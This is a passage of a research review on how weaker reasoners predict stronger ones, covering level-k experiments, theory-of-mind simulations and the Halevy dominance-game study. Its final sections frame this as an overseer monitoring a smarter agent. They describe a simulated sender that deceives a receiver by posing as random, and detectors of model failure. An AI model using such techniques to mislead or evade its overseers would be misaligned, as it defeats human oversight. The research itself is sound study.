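Chen and colleagues argue that Georganas's group found so little stability because people's beliefs about their opponents hid it. Rankings were more stable against robots than against people, especially among students who had not yet played the other version. But even against people, students in Taiwan were far more likely to keep their order than to swap places. Uncontrolled beliefs therefore can't explain most of the difference between the two studies. The games and the methods of classification also differed, and either could matter as much as beliefs.

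Their evidence that playing against robots stabilises a student's exact order is weaker than they suggest. Against robots, 38.2 percent of students had the same order in both types of game, and they put chance at 32.9 percent (p = 0.057). Against people, 41.3 percent did, which they call no better than chance. However, both of their chance figures match a calculation that gives each student the lower of her two orders in both games. If the calculation instead uses the actual distribution of orders in each type of game, chance is 26.5 percent against robots and 31.9 percent against people. By that standard, students were more consistent than chance by about 12 points against robots and about 9 points against people, so the robots added little.

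Georganas and colleagues propose instead that people use different rules of thumb in different games, and that only some of those rules involve levels. In their guessing games, 14 percent of choices exactly matched a level's prediction. In an earlier study of the same kind of game, where participants first had to pass a test on finding best responses, 49 percent did. When Georganas's group changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one action was always best, very few students chose it, and overall behaviour hardly changed. If students weren't looking for best responses, their "levels" in these games reflect neither their limits nor their beliefs about others.

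The same contrast appeared when students learned something about their opponents. In the undercutting games, but not in the guessing games, they played at higher levels against the person with the best quiz scores in the room than against the person with the worst. Calling someone a weaker reasoner is therefore safest when one has measured her on the task in question. Her rank among other people may carry over to a different task, but her exact depth of reasoning often won't.

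### Asking for beliefs as well as choices

Most of these studies infer what players believe from what they choose. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, use data on both choices and beliefs. In their study, 394 Purdue University students played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in that round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another. Each student played 25 of these games against changing opponents. Before each game, they chose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many of the other students had chosen each strategy.

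A level-1 student in this study thinks all ten strategies are about equally common and chooses a good reply to that mixture. A level-2 student expects others to choose as level-1 students do, and replies to that. Researchers often can't tell the two apart from their choices alone. When the gains from cooperation are small, always defecting is the best reply both to random strategies and to opponents who always defect, so students at either level may choose it.

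Gill and Rosokha allowed for errors that cost up to about 11 or 12 percent of the possible payoff, and sorted the students as follows:

| Beliefs and choices fit | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level-2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among students who fit only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual puzzles were 9 percentage points more likely to be level-2. The probability of being level-2 was also 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first. Both results held when Gill and Rosokha varied how much error they allowed.

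These results make it harder to separate ability from belief. A level-2 student differs from a level-1 student in what she expects other people to do, and the more able students were more likely to have the level-2 expectations. Ability may therefore affect the level at which people play partly by changing their beliefs. The study can't show where anyone's limit lies, because it did not include levels above 2, and about a third of the students fit neither level.

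Levels can rise with experience, without a tutorial or a description of the opponents. Gill and Rosokha found no sign that the more able students gained more from that experience. But in repeated guessing games, Gill and Prowse found that only the more able players adjusted to their opponents' ability.

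## Do weaker players learn to predict stronger ones through repeated play?

A player who meets the same opponents several times can see what they do, which should be more informative than a label such as "graduate student". Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, had 780 students at the University of Arizona play ten rounds against the same opponents. The numbers they chose moved towards the equilibrium, but in mixed groups the less able students fell further behind the more able ones as the rounds went on.

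### Ten rounds against the same opponents

The students first took a Raven test, which has 60 questions on finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. Gill and Prowse split the students in each session into a top half and a bottom half by score, then put them in groups of three. In 150 groups, all three students came from the same half, and the other 110 groups had students from both halves. Each student knew which half she and each of her opponents came from.

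Each group then played the guessing game ten times without changing members. The target was 70 percent of the average, the winner of each round got $6, and everybody saw all three numbers afterwards.

In the first round, the more able and less able halves of the students chose almost the same numbers, averaging 42.9 and 43.6. A difference appeared with experience, and by the tenth round the average was 4.3 in groups of only more able students and 8.2 in groups of only less able ones. In the last two rounds, all three members chose zero, the equilibrium, 29 percent of the time in the more able groups, 15 percent in the mixed groups and 13 percent in the less able groups.

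Weaker players faced stronger ones only in the mixed groups. There, both kinds of student chose similar numbers on average throughout, but the more able students won more money. Their lead was 11 cents in the first round, which could easily be chance, and 79 cents in the tenth, when the average player earned $2. Over all ten rounds, it was $3.56. A less able student in a mixed group won about 30 percent of her group's prize money over the whole game and 27 percent in the last round. An equal split would have given her 33 percent, so her disadvantage was real but fairly small.

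### Who moved up a level?

Like Nagel in her later rounds, Gill and Prowse count steps of reasoning from the previous round's average. A level-0 player copies that average, and each further level multiplies it by 0.7, so

level-k choice = (last round's average) × 0.7^k.

If the last average was 40, players at levels 0 to 4 pick 40, 28, 20, 14 and 10.

The model has five types of player who each stay at a fixed level, from 0 to 4, and four types of "rule learner", who gradually move up one level between the second round and the tenth. All nine types make random errors. Gill and Prowse estimated the share of players of each type and used those shares to calculate average levels.

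More able students averaged 1.76 levels in mixed groups and 1.97 when both opponents were also more able, a statistically significant rise. Less able students averaged 1.63 among themselves and 1.52 in mixed groups, but this fall was not significant. The two groups' responses also differed significantly from each other, which is the better test of whether ability affects how players adjust to stronger opponents.

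The less able students seem to have been capable of learning, but fewer of them were rule learners in mixed groups. When they played among themselves, 66 percent were rule learners, about the same as the 63 percent among more able students who played each other. In mixed groups, the share was 28 percent for the less able students and 60 percent for the more able. When Gill and Prowse removed rule learners from the model, it could no longer reproduce the widening gap in earnings.

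The study has no direct evidence about why the less able students stopped moving up in mixed groups. The researchers guess that losing money to the others discouraged these students. Another possible reason is that opponents who are themselves moving up are harder to learn from. Being placed in the bottom half doesn't seem to be the cause on its own. The dividing score varied between sessions, so students with the same score sometimes landed in different halves, and their choices and earnings did not differ significantly.

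### What the lost money measures

Gill and Prowse also simulated how much each of the nine types would have earned in rounds 2 to 10 against the opponents that each group of students faced. The gap between the best type's earnings and the students' own is how much more the students could have earned by playing like that type.

| Students | Opponents | Average level | Earned | Best type would earn | Left on the table |
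|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More able | More able | 1.97 | $18.00 | $22.59 | $4.59 (20%) |
| More able | Mixed groups | 1.76 | $19.73 | $24.33 | $4.61 (19%) |
| Less able | Less able | 1.63 | $18.00 | $23.75 | $5.75 (24%) |
| Less able | Mixed groups | 1.52 | $16.27 | $24.03 | $7.75 (32%) |

(Some differences are a cent out because of rounding.)

The less able students lost $2 more in mixed groups than among themselves, while the more able students lost about the same amount whoever they played. The best type could earn slightly more in the mixed groups ($24.03) than in the groups of less able students ($23.75), so stronger opponents did not make the game less profitable for someone who responded well. Responding well was also simple, since the best type for less able students in mixed groups was level 4, which means picking about a quarter of the last round's average every time.

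The best type in this model predicts its opponents poorly, so these losses should not be read as the result of mispredicting opponents. Suppose the last average was 40 and a level-4 player's two opponents play at levels 1 and 2. She expects both of them to pick 14, so she picks 10. They actually pick 28 and 20. The average is 19.3 and the target is 13.5, so she wins even though her predictions were too low by 14 and 6.

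A player can also predict her opponents perfectly and still pick the wrong number. If she correctly expects her two opponents to average 30, she should pick about 18, but she will pick 21 if she forgets to include her own number in the average. The model fits the data better when it assumes that students forget this, so some of the lost money is due to poor arithmetic.

*How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up study of the same game with 141 students at Purdue University. The students took a test of visual patterns and a test of judgment in workplace situations, which partly measures how well people deal with others. Higher scores on either test predicted higher levels, but the effect of judgment was about half as large and was no longer significant after controlling for the pattern test. The paper also cites research suggesting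 that people use cognitive ability mainly to work out best responses and a separate skill to form beliefs about others. If so, the students whom Gill and Prowse called less able may have been worse at calculating best responses rather than at reading their opponents.

Personality results from the original experiment, however, are a reason not to attribute everything to arithmetic. Among 270 students who also answered personality questionnaires, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable played at higher levels. Gill and Prowse suggest that this could be because agreeable people are better at understanding what others think. The effect of personality was smaller than that of the Raven score.

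The experiment also covers only a small gap between stronger and weaker players. The two halves differed by an average of 7 points on a 60-point test, and in mixed groups their average levels differed by about a quarter of a step. The results show that weaker players can fall behind slightly stronger ones even with full feedback, but they can't show how quickly the shortfall would grow as the gap widened.

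### People against programs of known depth

Researchers know exactly how deeply a program reasons because they set its depth themselves. Most experiments with such programs come from research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. These experiments measure depth of mentalising instead of level.

A depth-0 program tracks how often its opponent chooses each option and responds to that. A depth-1 program assumes that its opponent does this, works out what move the opponent therefore expects, and responds to the move the opponent would make against it. A depth-2 program considers that its opponent could be depth 0 or depth 1 and learns which from the opponent's moves. Depth numbers run one lower than level numbers, because a depth-0 program already best responds to its opponent's history and so plays like a level-1 player in rock-paper-scissors.

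In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play 60-trial games of hide and seek against these programs. Players had 1.3 seconds on each trial to guess whether the hider was behind a wall or a tree. The instructions let them believe that the hiders were other people in the room. Later, the same people played a casino version, choosing between two slot machines. In both versions, they faced the same kinds of program, as well as a random sequence that favoured one option 65 percent of the time. The researchers analysed data from 26 people.

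| Opponent | Roughly equivalent level | Hide and seek | Slot machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased random sequence | 0 | Won | Won |
| Depth 0 | 1 | Won | Broke even |
| Depth 1 | 2 | Won | Lost |
| Depth 2 | 3 | Broke even | Lost |

Average success rates in both games were close to 50 percent, but differed significantly from it. In hide and seek, players averaged 1.79 more correct guesses than wrong ones over 60 trials, a success rate of 51.5 percent. With slot machines, they averaged 1.28 fewer, or 48.9 percent. Since players roughly broke even with the depth-2 program in hide and seek, they must have averaged about 52 percent against the other three opponents. With slot machines, they beat the random sequence and broke even with depth 0, so they must have averaged below 48 percent against the two deeper programs. Success fell significantly as the opponent's depth rose.

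The same people did worse against the same programs when they didn't think they were playing against a mind. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, because they did equally well against the random sequence in both versions. Afterwards, most said they had tried to adapt to their opponents in hide and seek but had looked for patterns over time in the slot machines. However, everyone played the casino version second, so tiredness could have contributed. The instructions also didn't suggest that a slot machine might react to their choices.

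The casino players hardly improved over a session, although there was a pattern to learn. In simulations against a random opponent, a simple statistical formula based on both sides' past moves could predict between 72 and 86 percent of the programs' choices, with lower accuracy for deeper programs. As Devaine and colleagues point out, a player could therefore in principle have anticipated many of the moves without thinking about beliefs, but 60 quick trials were apparently not enough for people to find the pattern.

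A newer experiment had more encouraging results. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), 86 people played rock-paper-scissors in blocks of 40 rounds against programs fixed at level 0, 1 or 2. The players did not know which level they were facing or whether it had changed since the previous block. In a separate check, people could not tell these programs from human opponents.

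Players' average score (wins minus losses, divided by the number of rounds) was clearly above zero against all three levels. It fell by about 0.06 with each level, or 2.4 points over a 40-round block. Within a block, players increasingly used the strategy that beat the current opponent. About 80 percent adapted successfully to all three levels, so most people in this game did learn how deeply their opponent was reasoning.

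This is consistent with the hide-and-seek results. The newer study's level-2 program corresponds to depth 1 in hide and seek, which people also beat. People only broke even against the depth-2 program in hide and seek, and the newer study had no equivalent opponent.

It also had almost no players weaker than their opponents. Buergi and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of players could reach level 3, one step above the deepest program. The best-fitting model of the hide-and-seek players likewise put most of them at depth 2, the same as the program they drew with. These experiments therefore show that people can work out how deeply an opponent reasons when it reasons no more deeply than they can. They provide very little evidence about opponents that reason much more deeply.

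Facing a deeper opponent may also bring out deeper reasoning in people who are capable of it. Harmen de Weerd, an AI researcher at the University of Groningen, and his colleagues had people play a repeated negotiation game against programs that reasoned at different depths, without telling them the depth. According to *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), people reasoned at depth 2 much more often against a depth-2 program than against shallower ones. In the guessing game, the more able students also reasoned more deeply against stronger opponents, but the less able students did not, possibly because they were closer to their reasoning limit.

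### Does extra depth keep paying?

Simulations can pair agents with much larger differences in depth than experimenters can find among people. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulated agents up to depth 3 playing four competitive games. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors, two with five actions instead of three. In the fourth, each player had five tokens worth 1 to 5 and bid one in each of five rounds, so using a high token early left weaker bids for later rounds.

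These agents don't commit to one view of their opponent. An agent of depth 2 makes a separate prediction at each depth and keeps a confidence score for the predictions from depths 1 and 2. After each game, it updates each score c using a learning speed λ between 0 and 1:

- if the prediction was right, c becomes (1 − λ)c + λ;
- if it was wrong, c becomes (1 − λ)c.

With λ = 0.6, a score of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. But the score for a deeper form of mentalising doesn't change if a simpler form also predicted the move correctly. This makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent, and it may end up playing as though it reasons less deeply than it can.

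In all four games, agents at depths 1 and 2 clearly beat agents one step shallower. Going from depth 2 to depth 3 helped much less. The small number of actions in rock-paper-scissors doesn't fully explain this, since the same pattern appeared in the games with five actions. Deeper agents also did about as well against opponents two or more steps shallower as against opponents one step shallower. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) again found diminishing returns beyond depth 2 in a later simulation of trading.

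Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, got a similar result with agents from depth 0 to depth 4. They ran every possible pairing 500 times, for 512 trials each. In hide and seek, the deeper agent always won, but its winnings shrank as the gap in depth widened, because a deeper agent has more kinds of opponent to consider, which makes its predictions less certain. A depth-4 agent therefore exploits a depth-0 agent less effectively than a depth-1 agent does.

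Extra depth can even be harmful. In simulations from *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, a deep agent does worse because it mistakes a very simple opponent for a scheming one. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* reports that in simulated sales, an agent at depth 2 becomes so sceptical that an opponent at depth 3 can do little more to deceive it.

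All of this suggests that in small competitive games, the advantage of depth levels off at around two or three layers of beliefs but does not disappear. When Devaine and colleagues let more successful types of agent multiply over simulated generations, the deepest type eventually took over the whole population in the competitive game. Even with this levelling off, weaker agents can predict poorly. A depth-0 agent was almost always wrong about a depth-1 agent's next move, although guessing between the two options would have been right half the time. Agents of equal depth predicted each other no better than chance.

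The results were very different in the second game, where each agent preferred a different option but both did best if they chose the same one. Shallow agents predicted deeper partners accurately and benefited from their partners' depth. Depth-1 agents with deeper partners scored highest, and once both agents had reached depth 2, further depth made no difference.

Two depth-2 agents also coordinated well, even though neither could represent the other correctly. Typically, one came to believe its partner was at depth 0, and the other came to believe its partner was at depth 1. These mistaken beliefs were compatible, so each agent predicted the other's moves accurately. In these simulations, a weaker agent's ability to predict a stronger one depended less on the difference in depth than on whether the stronger agent benefited from being predictable.

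## What do people do when they cannot model their opponent?

A level-k player can always predict her opponent because she believes he reasons less deeply than she does, so she only has to repeat steps she has already taken. This method fails if she thinks he may reason more deeply than she can. Agranov and colleagues assumed that she then imagines an opponent exactly one level above her, while in Alaoui and Penta's model she plays at her own limit. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, consider a third possibility, that because she is rational herself, she can assume a more sophisticated opponent is rational too, even if she can't predict his choice. Their experiment measures how many people behave as though this is all they know about such an opponent.

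### An opponent who is predictable because he is rational

Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column. Each cell gives Ann's payoff in Canadian dollars, followed by Bob's. We can call this the dominance game:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row a** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| **Row b** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **Row c** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

Column A is Bob's dominant action because it pays him more than the other columns whichever row Ann picks. If Ann believes Bob is rational, she can predict that he will choose it without knowing how many steps of reasoning he takes or what he expects her to do. Her best reply is row c, which pays 12, so the game is worth exactly 12 to her.

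In a game like this, a more sophisticated opponent is no harder to predict than an equal, and may be easier, because he is less likely to overlook a dominant action. In one of Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, most students overlooked theirs. If an overseer could make one action the most rewarding in all circumstances, she could predict the agent's choice without following its reasoning, but she would still have to know what the agent finds rewarding.

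### An opponent whose rationality reveals nothing

Bob has no dominant action in the other game, which we can call the reasoning game:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **Row b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **Row c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **Row d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

If level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the row or column with the highest average payoff. Working upwards with best responses gives this:

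| Level | Ann's choice | Bob's choice | What Ann expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row a | Column C | 9 |
| 2 | Row a | Column B | 13 |
| 3 | Row b | Column B | 14 |
| 4 | Row b | Column C | 14 |

The choices repeat from level 5. From level 2 upwards, Ann always expects Bob to choose B or C, and she expects a payoff above 12 even if she isn't sure which he will choose. If she thinks the probability of B is q, row a is worth 13 − q and row b is worth 14q. The better row is worth least when q = 13/15, where it is worth 12.13. So a player at level 2 or above should value the reasoning game more than the dominance game.

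Now suppose Ann knows only that Bob is rational. Game theorists use rationalizability to work out what she can conclude. An action passes the first round if it is a best response to some belief about the other player. It passes the second round if it is a best response to some belief that gives no weight to actions that failed the first, and so on. Liu and Ziegler explain that if players are rational, certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end, they will choose only actions that pass every round. In games with a finite number of actions, the result is the same as repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Unlike level-k theory, rationalizability does not require an assumption about where people's reasoning starts.

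In the dominance game, A is the only column that passes the first round. In the reasoning game, all four columns pass, because each one is Bob's best reply to a different row. Further rounds don't eliminate any of them. Bob might choose column A because he expects row c. Ann might choose row c because she expects column D, Bob might choose column D because he expects row d, and Ann might choose row d because she expects column A. This reasoning returns to column A, and rows a and b form a similar loop with columns B and C.

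Level-k players stay in the loop containing B and C only because the level-1 choices are in that loop. If Ann doesn't know where Bob's reasoning starts, she can't tell which loop he is in, no matter how many steps of reasoning she does.

She may then value the reasoning game at much less than 12. If she thinks all four columns are equally likely, her best choice is row a, which is worth 9 on average. Even if she is nearly sure that Bob will choose B or C, each with the same probability, row a is worth less than 12 to her if she gives A more than a 4 percent chance.

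Anyone who values the dominance game at least as highly as the reasoning game is therefore not reasoning as the level-k model describes. The test can miss people who don't fit the model, because someone with no idea what Bob will do might still be optimistic about the reasoning game and so value it more highly.

### Giving the level-k model every chance

Defining levels too narrowly could by itself make a player fail this test, so Halevy and colleagues used a very permissive version of the model. Their level-1 player looks only at her own payoffs but can follow almost any sensible rule, such as choosing the row with the highest average or the one with the highest single payoff. The only restriction is that she never chooses a row if another row has better payoffs when both are sorted by size. For example, row c in the reasoning game offers 12, 11, 10 and 0, while row a offers 13, 12, 11 and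 0, so she never chooses row c.

The model allows players at higher levels to have any attitude to risk and any beliefs about how their opponents divide among the lower levels. In every case, it predicts that Ann will never choose rows c or d in the reasoning game, and that a rational Bob will never choose columns A or D.

Ann may also doubt that Bob is rational. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he will choose at random, row c in the dominance game is worth 10.40 to her, and row a in the reasoning game is worth at least 11.10. Doubts of this kind lower the value of both games but don't change which one a level-k player prefers. Her preference could change if she thought an irrational Bob was especially likely to choose column A in the reasoning game, where row a pays her nothing.

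### How the experiment worked

Halevy and colleagues ran the experiment online in April 2020 with 235 students at the University of Toronto, who all played Ann's role. Bob's choices came from nine people who had played earlier, some of them undergraduates from any subject and others economics doctoral students. The instructions described the doctoral students as having taken several advanced courses relevant to the experiment. Each of the nine had played against others from their own group.

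Participants played four games against each of two types of opponent, making eight choices in total. They had to spend at least three minutes on each choice and could write down their reasons for later.

The researchers then used choice lists to find out how much each game was worth to each participant. A list offered sure amounts from $8 to $14, rising by 25 cents a line. On each line, the participant said whether she would rather take the money or play the game with the row she had already chosen. If she preferred the game up to $11 and the money from $11.25, the game was worth about $11 to her. At the end, the researchers paid her according to one randomly selected line, so she had a reason to answer honestly.

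These valuations show how confident participants were, which a choice between the two games would not. Row c in the dominance game pays 12 if Bob chooses his dominant action, and 8 or nothing if he doesn't. A participant who chose row c and valued the game at 12 must therefore have been almost certain that Bob would choose his dominant action.

The other two games were controls. They kept Ann's payoffs from the dominance game but changed Bob's so that he had no dominant action. In one control game, the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. The other has a single equilibrium without randomising, and it pays Ann 12, as in the dominance game. Someone who simply likes small games, or games with one clear equilibrium, should also value at least one of the controls highly.

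Participants paid attention to Bob's payoffs. They chose row c two to three times as often in the dominance game as in either control game, even though their own payoffs were the same in all three games.

### About half of the choices did not fit

Each participant compared the two main games once for each type of opponent, giving 470 comparisons, of which the main analysis uses 343. Halevy and colleagues kept only cases in which the participant chose row c in the dominance game, since a level-1 player never does. They also dropped valuations above the most a participant could have earned from her chosen row.

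In 189 of the 343 cases (55.1 percent), the participant valued the dominance game at least as highly as the reasoning game, which contradicts the level-k model. The table shows how this share changes with other ways of selecting the data:

| Cases included | Number | Contradict the level-k model |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 470 | 54.9% |
| Main analysis | 343 | 55.1% |
| Valuations also make sense in both control games | 291 | 53.6% |
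| Without those suggesting a taste for clear equilibria | 268 | 48.5% |
| Without those valuing all three small games equally | 213 | 49.8% |
| Confident that the opponent is rational | 197 | 63.5% |

(The paper gives group sizes for the fourth row that add up to 225 instead of 268, so that figure may contain a mistake.)

The controls hardly change the result, so a preference for small or tidy games doesn't seem to explain it. Strong dislike of unknown odds doesn't explain it either. A person who judges a game by the worst belief she finds plausible could value the reasoning game at exactly 12, but she would also value both control games at 8. Only one choice in the data fits that pattern.

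Random errors in valuing the reasoning game could explain the rise to 63.5 percent. Halevy and colleagues counted participants as confident if they valued the dominance game at 12 or 12.25, the highest values that make sense for row c, so they had to give the reasoning game a higher value than other participants did to fit the model. In the other 146 cases, where participants valued the dominance game below 12, only 43.8 percent contradicted the model.

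In 29 cases, participants valued both games at exactly 12.25, and these ties count against the model. Some of these participants may have slightly preferred the reasoning game, but a list with 25-cent steps couldn't show this. If all 29 cases actually fit the model, the share that contradicts it would fall from 55.1 to 46.6 percent in the main analysis, and from 63.5 to 48.7 percent among confident participants. That is a worst case, since a risk-neutral level-k player would value the reasoning game at between 12 and 12.25 only if she thought column B was three to seven times as likely as column C. So "about half" is a reasonable summary of the results, but "nearly two thirds" of confident participants may be too high.

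Researchers who looked only at actions would have missed most of this. In the reasoning game, participants chose row a in 71 percent of the 343 cases and row b in 11 percent, and a level-k player might choose either. But row a is also the best choice for someone who thinks all four columns are equally likely, so it can come from a player with a precise prediction or from one with no idea what her opponent will do.

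### The opponent's label made little difference

If people preferred the dominance game because they feared a deeper reasoner, more of them should have preferred it against doctoral students than against undergraduates. Halevy and colleagues compared the two for the 144 participants who met the criteria of the main analysis against both types of opponent:

| Behaviour | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
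| Contradicts the model against both types | 57 | 39.6% |
| Fits the model against both types | 46 | 31.9% |
| Contradicts it only against undergraduates | 23 | 16.0% |
| Contradicts it only against doctoral students | 18 | 12.5% |

Almost 72 percent of participants behaved the same way against both opponents, compared with the 50 percent or so expected if their two answers had been unrelated. This is good evidence that the preferences weren't just noise, which is a concern when a result is close to half. It doesn't show what the preferences were about, because a stable dislike of complicated games would produce the same consistency.

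Those who did respond to the label did so in both directions. Overall, 80 of the 144 contradicted the model against undergraduates and 75 against doctoral students, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier draft of the paper, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) also reported that 59.1 percent of all 235 participants contradicted the model against undergraduates and 50.6 percent against doctoral students. This difference is less likely to be chance (p = 0.03 in a simple test on the participants who switched), and it is the opposite of what fear of a deeper reasoner would produce.

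The valuations show a similar pattern. According to the draft, when participants who preferred the dominance game against both types faced a doctoral student, the reasoning game gained about 46 cents in value relative to the dominance game. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the dominance game to gain value because doctoral students should be more certain to notice a dominant action. They suggested that doctoral students' unpredictability in the reasoning game had outweighed this effect, but unpredictability should have made the reasoning game less valuable. Perhaps some participants found the doctoral students easier to predict, despite their greater sophistication, because they expected trained economists to reason in the textbook way, which leads to columns B and C.

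The label had less effect in the reasoning game than in the guessing game, where undergraduates chose lower numbers against graduate students. This may be because nothing in the reasoning game suggests that deeper reasoners prefer any particular column.

### What else could explain the preference?

The participants' notes provide some evidence about their reasons. (One wrote that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking", as Halevy and colleagues report in the draft.) Among the confident cases, 105 came with notes on the reasoning game and 113 with notes on the dominance game. The table gives the share that preferred the reasoning game, depending on whether the note indicated that the opponent's choice was predictable:

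| Notes on | Opponent predictable | No such indication |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning game | 42.3% | 26.4% |
| The dominance game | 30.0% | 47.2% |

People were more likely to prefer a game if they had described their opponent in it as predictable. This is weak evidence that they valued predictability, because neither difference quite reaches significance at the 5 percent level on a simple test, and the people who chose to write notes may not be typical.

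The notes also suggest that some participants who preferred the dominance game could predict Bob in the reasoning game. In 30 of the 52 cases where a participant described him as predictable there, she valued the dominance game at least as highly. Some of these participants may have had a definite prediction that the level-k model doesn't allow. For example, if Ann is sure that Bob will choose column D, she chooses row c and expects 12, the same as the dominance game pays. She contradicts the model even though she has a precise prediction. In the 2021 draft, Halevy and colleagues described such people as unable to model their opponents. When they report the results in the 2025 version, they mostly draw only the safer conclusion that the reasoning falls outside the level-k model.

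Even a participant who really couldn't predict Bob might not have thought he was smarter than she was. She might have thought that he reasoned just as deeply but started from a different assumption, or she might have lacked confidence in her own reasoning. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* gives the example of two lawyers, Ann and Bob, who have faced each other before. Ann's experience may lead her to doubt that Bob is rational, or to think he is rational but doubt that he thinks she is. Either doubt would change her strategy, and neither comes from a limit on how far she can reason.

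The experiment measures how much people will give up to face a predictable opponent, but not how accurately they predict an unpredictable one. A participant might have valued the reasoning game at 9 and still guessed Bob's column correctly if asked, or valued it at 14 and been confidently wrong. Measuring accuracy would require asking participants for forecasts and comparing them with the choices of many more than nine opponents.

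## Can a weaker reasoner notice that its model of a stronger one has failed?

Many of the students in Halevy and colleagues' experiment preferred a game in which a rational opponent was easy to predict. An overseer may not get that choice, and she may trust a wrong model of the agent. According to Vinge's principle, nobody can reliably predict a smarter agent's exact moves, but she may still be able to notice when her model has failed. That should be easier than predicting, because she only has to compare what she expected with what happened. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that make this comparison. Their detector limits how much a deeper agent can take from a shallower one, but it often raises false alarms.

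### Why a shallow agent has no model of a deeper one

Alon and colleagues describe agents by depth of mentalising, as the hide-and-seek experiments did, but they start counting one step lower, at −1:

| Depth | What the agent models | Roughly equivalent level |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nobody | 0 |
| 0 | An agent of depth −1 | 1 |
| 1 | An agent of depth 0, including its beliefs | 2 |
| 2 | An agent of depth 1, including its beliefs about beliefs | 3 |

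If a depth-0 agent tried to build a complete model of a depth-1 agent, it would also have to model itself, because the depth-1 agent has a full model of it. That self-model would have to include the model it is trying to build, which would contain another copy of the agent, and so on without end. An agent that can hold only a finite number of nested beliefs has to stop somewhere, so it explains a deeper agent's behaviour using the shallower types it knows.

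Alon and colleagues' argument shows that a shallow agent cannot have a correct model of how a deeper agent thinks, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that shallow agents are "doomed to be manipulated". The argument does not rule out good predictions by other means. In Devaine and colleagues' hide-and-seek simulations, for example, a simple statistical formula predicted most of the programs' moves without modelling beliefs.

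### A sender that looks random

The main example is the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money, in steps of 0.1. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if it refuses.

Some senders have depth −1. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often. A threshold sender tries to keep as much as it can and gains from a deal only if it keeps more than a fixed amount, either 0.1 or 0.5. It opens with an offer close to zero, then offers less after an acceptance and more after a refusal.

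A depth-0 receiver knows about these senders and uses the offers to work out which one it faces. It refuses low offers from a threshold sender to raise the next offer. Refusing has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from it.

A depth-1 sender can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would rarely make. Under the paper's rules, an opening offer of 0.5 is about eight times as likely from the random sender as from a threshold sender. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts the low offers that follow. The receiver held this belief throughout the game, and the sender kept on average 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

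### Why Bayes' rule doesn't raise the alarm

The receiver updates its beliefs correctly after every offer, but Bayes' rule only compares the explanations the receiver already has. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a model can end up with all of the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as it never assigns zero probability to something that happens.

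Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, illustrate the problem with an agent that predicts another agent's choice among three actions:

| Round | Predicted chance of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Its predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 10%, 60% | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 20%, 30%, 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 70%, 10%, 20% | 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 0%, 40%, 60% | 3 | 60% |
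| 5 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 2 | 20% |

The model gave every action a nonzero probability, so the agent can't reject it outright. But if the predictions were right, a sequence at least this improbable would occur only about 6 times in 1,000. That is a good reason to doubt the model, even if the agent has no better model to replace it.

This calculation can't detect a sender posing as random. Under the random model, 12 offers of 0.1 are as probable as any other sequence of 12 offers. The receiver has to look at something other than probability, such as how varied the offers are or their total.

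Albrecht and Ramamoorthy propose a general test that calculates several scores for the observed actions, compares them with the scores of actions sampled from the model, and rejects the model if the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. They report high accuracy in their experiments but recommend combining the test's result with other evidence.

### How the detector works

Alon and colleagues developed a detector specifically for agents facing deeper opponents. In the ultimatum game, the receiver does the following in each round:

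1. For each type of sender it knows, it simulates 200 possible histories of the game so far.
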